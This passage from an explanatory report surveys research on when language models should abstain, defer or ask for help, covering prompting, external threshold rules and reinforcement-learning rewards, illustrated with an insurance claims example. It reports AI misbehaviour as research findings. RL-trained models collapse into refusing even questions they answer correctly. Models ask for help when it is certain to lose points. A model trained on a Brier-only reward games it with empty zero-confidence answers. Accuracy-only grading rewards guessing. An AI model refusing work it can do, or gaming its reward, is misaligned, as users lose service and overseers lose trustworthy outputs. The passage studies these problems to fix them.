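*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite error, asking for help that isn't worth its price. Seven open models answered 2,291 multiple-choice questions under 54 combinations of expert accuracy, fixed fee and waiting cost. A right answer from either the model or the expert earned 1 point, and a wrong one earned 0. As in the claims example, the model should ask only when its own chance of being right is below the expert's accuracy minus the cost of help.

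At the highest waiting cost, 1.5 points, this calculation isn't necessary because asking always scores worse than answering. A model that asks gets at most −0.5 points, even if the expert is correct, while a model that gives a wrong answer of its own gets 0. The models still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of questions.

A small charge often had the opposite of its intended effect. Raising the waiting cost from 0 to 0.1 points should have lowered the rate of asking by 10 to 16 percentage points, but in four of the seven models the rate rose by 12 to 14 percentage points. Just stating that the expert would reply after 0 seconds, with no points at stake, raised the rate by up to 23 percentage points in five models. This suggests that some of the effect came from drawing attention to the expert, though You and colleagues don't establish the cause. A €1 charge in a claims prompt could similarly produce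 more escalations than no charge.

The expert's stated accuracy also had little effect on how often the models asked for help. When help was free, raising that accuracy from 60% to 95% should have raised the rate of asking by 42 to 72 points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. The models did ask more often when their own confidence was low, so a complete lack of self-knowledge doesn't explain the result.

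All seven models could pick the larger of two numbers almost every time, so difficulty reading the numbers doesn't explain the results. But when given the accuracies and the cost, they chose the better action only 59% to 69% of the time, when always choosing the same action would have scored 50%. When You and colleagues calculated both expected scores for them, the models chose the better action between 83% and nearly 100% of the time. However, adding a table of those scores to real science questions made the models' own answers worse, by 6 to 36 points in one version of the test.

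You et al. chose seven models, leaving out any that almost always or almost never asked for help when it was free. Because of this selection, they also ran a simpler test on 46 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, from nine developers. At the highest cost, 28 of them clearly asked for help on more than 5% of questions, and 16 on more than half. The error is common, but an insurer can't assume that its own model makes it.

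### Why the results differ

GPT-5-mini responded to a stated cost in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment but barely responded to error penalties in the other two studies that tested it. Because the model was the same, the difference must come from the task. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave the model the accuracy figure and had it commit to a prediction before they asked whether to act. Wang and colleagues had the model answer, judge its own confidence and apply the penalty in one reply. Wu and colleagues found that models failed when they had to combine these jobs, which fits this explanation.

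Even when Moon showed the small models their own answers with a stated probability of being right, they barely responded to the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did respond when given the probability. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only about 3 percentage points.

Reasoning also matters, but a lack of it can't explain every case where a model ignores the penalty. You et al. switched reasoning off in their main experiments and took the model's decision from the first digit of its reply. A model with room to calculate might have noticed that asking was bound to lose points. But Wang et al. tested two models that reason at length, and both ignored the penalty too.

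A model may find a stated threshold easier to follow than a price, because it doesn't have to calculate the break-even point. Kumaran and colleagues told models to rate their confidence silently, compare it with a given figure and abstain if it was lower. Abstention rose with the figure in all four models they analyzed, and confidence measured before the instruction still helped to predict which questions a model would decline. In their fitted equation, GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain when

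instructed threshold = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in percent. A perfect follower would have a threshold equal to its confidence. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o abstained half the time when the instruction required only 46%. By the same equation, it would still abstain half the time at 100% confidence if the instruction required 82%.

These results probably overstate how well models follow a threshold in general. The first prompt hardly worked on Gemma 3 27B, so the researchers wrote 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. They left out a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, because it abstained on only 4% of questions when it was free to choose. Moon also stated thresholds directly and found that models did not respond to them, though those models were much smaller.

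The same experiment provides some of the best evidence that confidence affects deferral. Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's internal activity along a direction that separates high-confidence from low-confidence cases. Gemma abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest push toward high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came through changes in confidence and about a quarter through changes in the rule for acting on it. So a model may use its confidence to decide whether to defer and still not respond to the stated price.

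Finally, abstaining and consulting an expert are different decisions. To abstain well, a model has to consider its own chance of being right and the stated price. To consult well, it also has to consider the expert's accuracy, which the models in You and colleagues' tests mostly failed to do. Models typically abstained too rarely in Wang and colleagues' tests but asked for help too often in You and colleagues'. A test in which the model's only alternative to answering is "I don't know" is therefore a poor guide to how often a claims system will send work to a clerk.

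### Training a model to follow the price

If a prompt isn't enough, the developer can fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples of the desired behavior. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju taught Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation for whether to escalate. If the prompt gives an accuracy of 70% and an error costs four times as much as escalating, the model multiplies the 30% error rate by 4, gets 1.2, and escalates because 1.2 is above 1. They trained it on three kinds of decision with cost ratios from 2 to 50. The model then made the right choice in nearly every test case, including on film recommendations, which it had not seen in training.

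The share of right choices dropped to about 84% when the prompt no longer included the accuracy. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually somewhere between 75% and 85%. This did little harm at extreme cost ratios. At a ratio of 50, for example, the threshold is 98%, so any figure in that range leads the model to escalate, which is usually right. At a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, so the invented figures nearly always led the model to act, and only 48% to 68% of its choices were right. The training had taught the model to use a probability but not to estimate one. An insurer could use such a model if other software supplied the accuracy for each type of claim.

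You et al. instead trained three models using each model's own measured confidence. On new questions with similar prices, this cut the points lost through bad choices by 59% to 87%. But much of the gain didn't depend on reading the prices. In one comparison with Qwen3-4B, they trained the model toward decisions that didn't match the prices in the prompt, and the loss still fell by 56%, compared with 80% when the prices matched. The model could avoid many bad choices just by asking less often. The version trained on mismatched prices did worse than the untrained model when the charge applied to answering alone instead of asking.

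Training also made decisions less consistent. You et al. gave each model groups of three combinations of accuracy and cost that had the same expected score, so it should have made the same choice within each group. The choices differed in 5% to 10% of these groups before training and in 11% to 31% afterwards. Some increase is understandable, since a model that ignores the price is perfectly consistent. But because of this inconsistency, an insurer should test the exact wording and combinations of costs it plans to use.

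The training barely affected calibration. The gap between confidence and accuracy on ordinary questions changed by −2.0 to +3.4 points. However, the training method penalized changes in the model's answer probabilities, so we can't infer from this result what an unrestricted penalty would do.

Moon's experiment shows that trained deferral can be fragile. After training at thresholds of 50% and 90%, a small model answered 31% of questions at 50% but only 17% at the more lenient 30%, which it hadn't seen in training. A version trained at four thresholds did better, answering 64% of questions at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised the share of questions answered at the 75% threshold to at least 93% in both versions. All three teams trained models to match decisions or scores calculated in advance; reinforcement learning can instead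 penalize a model for errors in its own attempts.

### Applying the threshold outside the model

Ordinary software can compare a model's confidence with the threshold, which models have difficulty doing. Wang and colleagues applied the λ/(1 + λ) threshold to each model's stated confidence afterwards. The table below gives average scores for penalties of 10 or more, with each score divided by 1 + λ so that different penalties are comparable. A model that always abstains scores 0.

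| Test | GPT-5-mini alone | GPT-5-mini with the rule | GPT-5-nano alone | GPT-5-nano with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPQA Diamond | −0.181 | 0.007 | −0.274 | 0.000 |
| GSM8K | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

The rule removed most of the losses on the two harder tests, but largely through refusals. On Humanity's Last Exam, none of the ten models scored higher with the rule than it would have by refusing every question. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, stated an average confidence of 91% on that test, with an average gap of 84 points between its confidence and its accuracy. GPT-5-nano instead understated its confidence on the easy arithmetic questions, so the rule discarded right answers. The rule was more clearly useful when answering was often worthwhile. Averaged over all penalties on GPQA, it raised GPT-5-mini's score from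 0.252 to 0.320.

You et al. tested an external rule for deciding when each of eight models should pass a trivia question to a larger model. They kept both the smaller models' answers and the larger model's answers fixed, so only the choice between them could affect the score. The rule scored 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the models' own choices. It also avoided the drop in accuracy that came from putting expected scores in the prompt.

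A simpler rule, which ignored the model's confidence in each question and used only its average accuracy on earlier questions, worked about as well, gaining 0.185 to 0.276 points. Confidence in individual cases may still be useful, because in seven of the 18 conditions the best choice was the same for every question. The expert was right 64% of the time, so asking was never worthwhile when the penalty for waiting was 0.8 or 1.5 points, and always worthwhile when the penalty for answering alone was at least 0.45 points. An insurer whose claims mostly lie near the threshold would gain more from good confidence figures, but average accuracy by type of claim is a simple place to start.

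A rule applied outside the model doesn't always beat a good prompt. Zong and colleagues compared the I-CALM prompt with a rule that kept the same number of answers, those with the highest stated confidence. The rule was slightly better for GPT-5-mini, with 68% of the kept answers right against 65% for I-CALM. I-CALM was slightly better for a Gemini model and clearly better for Llama 3 8B. But the rule lets the operator set the coverage directly, without having to test a prompt to see its effect.

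The rule also needs confidence figures that are accurate for the cases it handles. Moon corrected small models' confidence using their results on one set of trivia questions, then applied a 75% threshold to a different set. The models answered 29% of the new questions and did worse than they would have by refusing them all. Corrections based on the same kind of question worked much better, and at a 50% threshold they beat the "I abstain" prompt for all 12 models.

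No correction can help if a model's confidence scores don't distinguish good answers from bad ones. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, Gupta (2026) had models sort helpdesk tickets into eight categories. A wrong category cost five times as much as human review, so tickets with confidence below 80% went to a person. In one setup, GPT-4o-mini gave every ticket a confidence of 100% but was right on 46%. Correcting its confidence lowered every score to 48%, so all the tickets went to a person. This happened in seven of the eight combinations of model and prompt, and in the eighth the system handled only 19 of 1,000 tickets.

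Sending everything to a person was still the right decision for models that were wrong more than half the time. The remedy was a better classifier, a simple statistical model that Gupta trained on about 33,000 labelled tickets. It classified 85% of tickets correctly. With a threshold of 60%, chosen on separate tickets, it sent 3.5% of all tickets to the wrong place, down from 15.3% without deferral, and cut the average cost by 38%.

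## Training with a price in the reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. A developer can therefore include the price of deferral in the scores. The usual scheme gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for deferring and −λ for a wrong answer, so answering scores higher on average than deferring only when the probability of being correct is above λ/(1 + λ). Several teams have cut errors substantially this way. But the same rewards can train a model to refuse everything, and a common step in the calculation can remove λ from the training signal.

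### How the reward changes the model

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. For each training question, the model produces a group of attempts, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. GRPO then calculates each attempt's *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

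Suppose the claims system attempts the same claim eight times, deciding correctly three times, deciding wrongly twice and escalating three times. If λ is 1, the average reward is (3 − 2)/8 = 0.125. Before the division, each correct decision has an advantage of 0.875, each wrong one −1.125 and each escalation −0.125, so training makes escalation slightly less likely. This is right because 60% of the system's five decisions were correct, which is above the threshold of 50%. If λ is 9, the average reward falls to −1.875 and the advantage of escalating rises to 1.875. The system then learns to escalate this claim, which is right because 60% is well below the threshold of 90%.

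Many versions of the method add an *anchor*, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a small number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the new model's probabilities differ from the starting model's. Developers expect the anchor to stop training from changing the model more than the task requires.

### Results with a fixed penalty

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, set λ at 1 and trained models on factual questions with retrieved documents. Wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. A reward that treated abstentions as errors produced slightly more right answers (60.3%) but about twice as many wrong ones (39.5%), because the model almost stopped abstaining. On a set of questions that hardly any method could answer, the model trained with the three-outcome reward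 abstained 84.5% of the time.

The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining. With a penalty of half a point, the model abstained on 15.4% of questions and got 26.9% wrong. With a bonus of half a point, it abstained on 33.7% and got 15.8% wrong. Wei and colleagues prefer a reward of zero because it gave the best score for right answers minus wrong ones. However, that score also gives no points for abstaining, so it favors the model trained with a reward of zero. If an abstention is worth half a point in use, the model trained with the half-point bonus scores about 52 points and the zero-reward model about 49.

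*TIAR* keeps λ at 1 but adjusts the advantage of abstaining for each question. If a share s of the answers in a group were right, it adds 1 − 2s to the advantage of each abstention. The adjustment ranges from +1 when every answer is wrong to −1 when every answer is right. It is zero when half are right, so it strengthens the pressure on either side of the 50% threshold without moving the threshold. *TIAR* preserved accuracy but beat the fixed scheme on only 17 of 31 sets of test questions, and each result comes from a single training run, so any benefit is probably small.

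Higher penalties have larger effects. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, trained a separate model for each value of λ, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. Their first task was a logic puzzle in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. With λ at 0, a small model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ at 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong, and it abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. They then trained a larger model on difficult school competition problems in mathematics:

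| λ in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 11.4% | almost none |
| 1 | 88% | 6.3% | 6% |
| 10 | 63% | 2.8% | 34% |

In this table, raising λ from 0 to 1 reduced errors by five points and right answers by one point. Raising it from 1 to 10 reduced errors by another 3.5 points but right answers by about 25 points, which is worthwhile only if an error does at least seven times as much harm as a right answer does good.

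Mohamadi and colleagues also chained the models, starting with the most cautious and passing each unanswered problem to the next. A chain that stopped at the λ = 1 model got 88.5% of the problems right, got 6.9% wrong, and left 4.6% unanswered, which an insurer could send to a clerk. But the λ = 1 model did almost as well alone.

### Collapse into refusing everything

With λ at 20, the puzzle model learned to abstain on every puzzle. With λ at 10, it came close, abstaining on 97% of easy puzzles around step 80 of training, but this fell to 10% by step 300. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain how a model can get stuck abstaining even though it would earn more reward by answering many of the questions.

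The danger arises when answering everything loses points on average, which happens whenever the model's average accuracy is below the threshold. Many people who want a model to defer are in exactly that position. The pet insurer's system is right on 82% of claims, and the threshold that allows for the clerk's errors is 92%, or λ = 11.5. Suppose 700 of the day's 1,000 claims are routine, and the system gets 97% of them right, while 300 are difficult, and it gets 47% of them right. The total rewards would be:

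| Policy | Routine claims | Difficult claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settle everything | 437.5 | −1,687.5 | −1,250 |
| Escalate everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Settle only routine claims | 437.5 | 0 | 437.5 |

The best policy is to settle the routine claims and escalate the difficult ones. Training would find this policy if each claim had its own parameters, but in a real model the same parameters affect whether it settles any claim. Early in training, before the model has learned to tell routine claims from difficult ones, the difficult claims lower its general tendency to settle almost four times as strongly as the routine claims raise it, so the model stops settling routine claims too.

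It may then fail to recover because the training signal fades. Let a be the probability that the system answers. The model calculates a from an internal score v using an S-shaped curve, which is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Training changes v, and the slope of the curve, a(1 − a), appears in both of the forces that act on it:

push from the reward = a(1 − a) × expected gain from answering

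pull from the anchor = a(1 − a) × β × (starting v − current v)

The slope is 0.25 when the system answers half the time, about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, and 0.0001 when it answers one time in 10,000. Settling a routine claim would still earn 0.625 points on average, but the system now settles one so rarely that the reward has almost no influence. The anchor does little to pull the system back, because the distance between the starting v and the current v grows far more slowly than the slope shrinks.

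The KL anchor also barely penalizes escalating every claim. If the starting model escalated 12% of claims, a model that escalates all of them has a KL divergence from it of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β at 0.01, the penalty is about 0.02 points per claim, while the system gains more than one point per claim by no longer settling most claims.

Che and colleagues produced the collapse in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, using short trivia questions. The model had to begin each reply with a marker for either answering or refusing, so the researchers could measure its exact probability of answering. They mixed questions it usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, in proportions that made answering everything a losing policy. They then tracked 500 separate questions that the model usually got right. In all three runs, its median probability of answering these fell from 1.000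 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps.

The model was still right 94% to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to reply. In a control experiment, they removed the reward signal from only the difficult questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. At the end of training, the reward's gradient (its push on the parameters) was zero in the collapsed model and 108 in the control. The anchor's gradient in the collapsed model was below 0.000000001.

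Collapse isn't always permanent. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the probability of answering stayed near one in 10,000 for roughly 6,000 steps, then recovered on most of the easier questions. But *TIAR*'s models trained for only 20 steps, so a developer could easily stop long before any recovery.

The average reward can't be used to detect the collapse, because it rises toward zero as the model refuses more often, which looks like successful learning. An insurer should therefore also track coverage on claims that it knows the system can settle. Discarding groups in which every attempt is a refusal, and sampling new ones, doesn't prevent the collapse. Each update then takes more attempts, but the average effect per attempt, including the discarded ones, stays the same. Reversing the KL divergence would help, because the penalty would then grow without limit as the model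 stopped doing something that the starting model often did.

Che and colleagues designed their mixture of questions to cause the collapse, and they tested one family of models. A model that can refuse at any point in its reply may behave differently. The collapse is also not necessarily permanent, even when answering scores worse than refusing on average. With λ at 10, the puzzle model had to be right more than 91% of the time for answering to score better. It still recovered, although even a model trained purely for accuracy got only 84% right.

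### How dividing by the standard deviation erases the price

The collapse experiment left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so the division can't have caused that collapse. It causes a different problem. Suppose the claims system attempts a claim eight times, decides wrongly twice and escalates six times. The advantages with and without the division are:

| λ | Average reward | Standard deviation | Wrong decision, without division | Escalation, without division | Wrong decision, with division | Escalation, with division |
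|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.43 | −0.75 | 0.25 | −1.73 | 0.58 |
| 9 | −2.25 | 3.90 | −6.75 | 2.25 | −1.73 | 0.58 |

Making the penalty for errors nine times as large multiplies both the standard deviation and the gap between the rewards by nine, so the division cancels the change. The same cancellation happens in any group with only two different rewards. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero. The advantages depend on the size of λ only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and deferrals, and *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* found that such groups were rare and became rarer during training.

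The learned threshold can then drift to one half. Suppose the system has become so cautious that it decides at most once in a group of eight attempts. If that decision is right, the rewards are a 1 and seven zeros, and the decision's advantage is 0.875/0.331, or 2.65. If it is wrong, its advantage is −2.65, whether λ is 1 or 100. Right and wrong decisions therefore have equal and opposite effects on the system's tendency to decide, so it learns to settle any claim that it gets right more than half the time. An insurer that set λ at 11.5 to require 92% confidence could end up with a system that settles claims when it has only a 60% chance of being right. Settling such a claim has an expected cost of €80, while escalating it would cost €16.

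Che and colleagues show that the threshold moves to one half only when the model answers a question less than about once per group. When it answers more often, the threshold stays where intended, but raising the penalty λ has less and less effect. In one calculation, for a question the model gets right 30% of the time, raising λ from 9 to 200 strengthened the push against answering by only 6%. If the model's accuracy on a question is between one half and the intended threshold, training pushes it to answer more when it answers less than about once per group, and to defer more when it answers more often than that. The model can therefore settle at answering about once per group, where the group size, not λ, determines how often it defers.

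This is compatible with the reported successes of fixed penalties. Wei and colleagues and *TIAR* set λ at 1, where the intended threshold is one half anyway. Mohamadi and colleagues used higher penalties, but they trained their puzzle models with a variant of GRPO that omits the division. The erasure is also incomplete. Wei and colleagues kept the division, yet changing the reward for abstaining still moved abstention between 15% and 34%, presumably because enough groups contained all three outcomes.

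### One model that follows a stated target

An insurer whose clerks are busier on Mondays would prefer one model that follows whatever confidence threshold the prompt states that day. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train such a model using Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each training example, they drew a threshold t at random, stated it in the prompt and set the error penalty to match. The model became more cautious overall, but its refusal rate hardly depended on t. It refused too often even at a threshold of zero, where wrong answers carried no penalty.

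Mohamadi and colleagues had slightly more success when they put the penalty, λ, in the prompt. Abstention rose with λ, but only by 8 percentage points, compared with 34 points across their separately trained models. A model trained at the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better than the model given λ in its prompt, which suggests that the prompted model had mostly learned the average penalty.

Wu and colleagues attributed their failure to the noise from mixing so many thresholds. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* instead attributes it to the division by the standard deviation. Its method, RLEC, omits that division, so an advantage is the reward minus the group's average, and a larger penalty produces a larger update.

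Leaving out the division creates a new difficulty. The penalty rises steeply with the target, so examples with high targets can dominate the updates and make training unstable. RLEC multiplies all three rewards by (1 − t)^b, where b controls how strongly it shrinks the rewards at high targets. This scaling doesn't move the break-even point:

| Target t | Right / wrong with b = 0 | Right / wrong with b = 1 |
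|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 / −1 | 0.5 / −0.5 |
| 0.9 | 1 / −9 | 0.1 / −0.9 |

In training, however, the two versions worked differently. With b fixed at 0, the model learned to distinguish the targets early, but its abstention rate fluctuated sharply. With b fixed at 1, it barely distinguished them. RLEC therefore raises b gradually from 0 to 1, which gives a strong signal at the start and more stable updates later.

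The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 30,000 questions in mathematics and multi-step factual reasoning, with targets of up to 0.9, and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention increased from about 19% to 49% and selective accuracy from about 68% to 81%. When they put the division back, abstention was nearly the same at targets of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, which is good evidence that the division had been hiding the target's effect. Training also did little harm to the model's ability to answer. When it had to answer every question, it got 46.6% right, compared with 47.1% for a model trained only for correctness.

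But 81% is well short of the 90% target in the prompt. The shortfall was largest on questions that require recalling obscure facts. On one such benchmark, accuracy was 38 percentage points below the target on average, while on two mathematics benchmarks it always reached the target. The model had learned to respond to the number in the prompt, but it was still far too confident on some subjects to reach the target, so an insurer would have to check its accuracy on each type of claim separately.

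### Training a confidence report instead

The other repair removes deferral from training. The model answers every question and states its confidence, and when the system is in use, ordinary software compares that confidence with the threshold to decide whether to defer. Since the model can't defer during training, its probability of answering can't fall to zero, and every attempt gives the training algorithm some information about accuracy.

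This works only if the reward makes reporting accurate confidence the best policy. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives the best expected score when the stated probability equals the true one. A common example, the Brier score, deducts the square of the difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Reporting 70% gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while reporting either 50% or 90% gives 0.25.

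Some reasonable-looking formulas are not proper. If the penalty were the plain difference between the report and the outcome, without squaring, a system that is right 70% of the time would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%, so training would reward exaggeration.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the Brier score with a point for correctness, in a method called RLCR:

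reward = correctness − (confidence − correctness)²

Under RLCR, a right answer given with 80% confidence earns 0.96. A wrong answer loses 0.64 at 80% confidence but only 0.01 at 10%. Wu and colleagues show that this reward is a rescaled three-outcome reward averaged over every threshold from 0 to 1, so RLCR in effect trains the model for all prices at once.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. The model's confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 3 percentage points, compared with 37 for a model trained only for correctness. Their accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 21 points, compared with 46. That is a large improvement, but an insurer with a 92% threshold couldn't rely on confidence that is off by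 21 points, so it would need to train or correct the model on the insurer's own claims.

The point for correctness is essential, because a scoring rule alone can reward a model for getting worse. If p is the chance of being right and the model reports it accurately, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p). Adding a point for each right answer makes the expected reward p − p(1 − p), which is p²:

| Chance of being right | Brier score alone | Brier score plus 1 point for a right answer |
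|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 |

If the reward is the Brier score alone, a model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence loses an average of 0.21 points per question. It could avoid that loss by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on this reward, it gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, so its accuracy was zero and its calibration was perfect.

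The reward for correctness also has to be large enough. With a reward of 1 point, the expected reward p² barely rises when p is near zero, so a model that is nearly always wrong gains little reward by improving. Che and colleagues therefore recommend more than 1 point, and use 2. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, penalizes confident errors without limit, so no fixed reward for correctness is always enough. With a 1-point reward, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberate mistake stated with zero confidence would earn 0. In a simple guessing task, a model that Damani and colleagues trained with this score gave an invalid answer almost every time, though one trained on their factual questions did not.

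Che and colleagues applied this repair to the collapsed model, using the same mixture of questions. Coverage rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They read the model's confidence from its internal activity, so the experiment doesn't show that confidence stated in words would work as well.

### Choosing between a target and a confidence report

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* compares its method, RLEC, with RLCR by applying each confidence target t to RLCR's stated confidence. It scores a right answer as 1 − t and a wrong one as −t, then averages over targets and benchmarks. RLCR scored higher with a 4-billion-parameter model (0.173 against 0.153), and RLEC scored higher with a 30-billion-parameter one (0.188 against 0.146), so the comparison doesn't show which method is better in general. Both methods have so far been used only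 on questions that a grader can mark right or wrong, and a deferral ended the task. A claims system would also have to learn from cases in which the clerk makes a mistake.

A confidence report has more uses, because an insurer can apply different thresholds to refusals, payments and reptile claims, and can compare the reports with the outcomes. Training with a three-outcome reward doesn't teach a model to report its confidence accurately. Damani and colleagues trained a model with half a point for abstaining, then made it answer every question and state its confidence. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 31 percentage points, only slightly better than the 37 after training for correctness alone. During training, the model had only needed to learn whether each answer's chance of being correct was above a single threshold.

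RLEC offers finer control than RLCR. On competition mathematics, its abstention rate rose steadily as the researchers raised the target in steps of 0.01, even up to 0.95, which was beyond the range used in training. The RLCR model stated its confidence only in steps of 0.1, so thresholds of 0.92, 0.95 and 0.97 would all have the same effect. An insurer that chose confidence reports would therefore have to train the model to report confidence in finer steps between 0.9 and 1, and test that it does.

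## Whether penalizing deferral breeds overconfidence

An insurer that penalizes its claims system €20 for every escalation wants the system to settle more claims without overrating its own decisions. Training could produce both effects, because the same parameters affect what the system does, what confidence it states and how it assesses a claim internally. Researchers use "overconfident" for problems in any of these three, so the evidence on each has to be considered separately.

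### Three things a penalty could change

A penalty on deferral could lower the confidence threshold for deciding without help, so that the system settles claims it used to escalate even though its confidence in them hasn't changed. It could inflate the confidence the system states. Or it could damage the internal estimate, the information inside the network about whether an answer is right, which researchers read with a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns to predict from the network's internal activity whether each answer is correct.

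Suppose the system gets a certain group of claims right 85% of the time and used to escalate them, because its threshold was 92%. After training with the charge, it settles them all. To find out why, the insurer can make the system decide every claim, ask how confident it is, and fit a probe:

| What training changed | Stated confidence in these claims | What the probe shows |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold | Still about 85% | It still separates these claims from safer ones |
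| The stated confidence | Perhaps 95% | It still separates these claims from safer ones |
| The internal estimate | Probably too high | It confuses them with claims the system gets right 97% of the time |

All three rows have the same escalation rate, but they need different remedies. If the threshold fell, an outside rule would be enough to offset the change. If the stated confidence rose, the insurer would have to correct the reports or use the probe. If the internal estimate lost information, no correction could recover it, and the insurer would need more training or another way to assess the claims.

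The comparison has to use the same questions before and after training. Once a model stops deferring, it attempts harder questions, so the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy can widen even if its confidence in each answer stays the same. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) therefore compares accuracy and calibration only on questions that both models attempted, and counts unattempted questions separately.

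Researchers can locate the threshold by measuring a model's confidence first and then fitting a curve that relates it to later abstention. Kumaran and colleagues did this with GPT-4o, which abstained half the time when its confidence was about 77%. A 10-point rise in confidence lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Repeating the fit after training would show whether the threshold had moved.

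A newly fitted probe can't detect a uniform exaggeration in a model's confidence. Researchers fit the probe to answers they have already marked right or wrong, which corrects the exaggeration. A probe that still works shows that the network has kept information about whether its answers are right, but the model could be acting on an inflated version of it.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Much of the worry that penalizing deferral breeds overconfidence comes from an argument about tests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, begin with the gaps in knowledge that remain after a model has learned to predict text. A model can learn spelling from its patterns, but it can't work out a birthday it has rarely seen, because birthdays follow no pattern. In their simplified setting, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly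 once in the training data, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A model will therefore often have good reason to be unsure.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but most tests measure only accuracy, so a guess never scores worse than that answer. Developers who use those scores to choose data, algorithms and models therefore favor models that guess. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of those answers wrong, while GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors.

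Kalai and colleagues propose an *open rubric*, which states the scoring rule alongside each question. For example, if the prompt specifies that a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1, the model should abstain when it is less than 50% likely to be right. If errors carry no penalty, the prompt includes that too, and the model can guess without misleading anyone.

To see how this changes developers' incentives, they tested a simple way of reducing errors. The model answers each question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. In the table, each cell gives the score without this check, then with it:

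| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Right minus wrong, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71, 0.61 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.46, 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49, 0.42 | 0.50, 0.51 | 0.18, 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49, 0.36 | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37, 0.34 | 0.46, 0.47 | 0.14, 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy when the rule was not stated, so a developer who cared about that score would have dropped the check. But the check helped every model when the rule was stated. In the middle column, it helped partly because it had changed, so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

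Stating the rule also helped without the check. GPT-5's score for right answers minus wrong ones rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by refusing every question.

Kalai and colleagues describe those negative scores as strong overconfidence. A low threshold for answering could equally produce them, since the score depends only on which questions a model answers and gets right. The argument about incentives is also about which action scores best, not what the model believes. A student who guesses on an exam without negative marking can know that it is a guess. By itself, the argument predicts that grading by accuracy will lower the threshold. Whether such grading also makes models overrate their answers depends on what happens in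 training.

### Refusals and confidence after training

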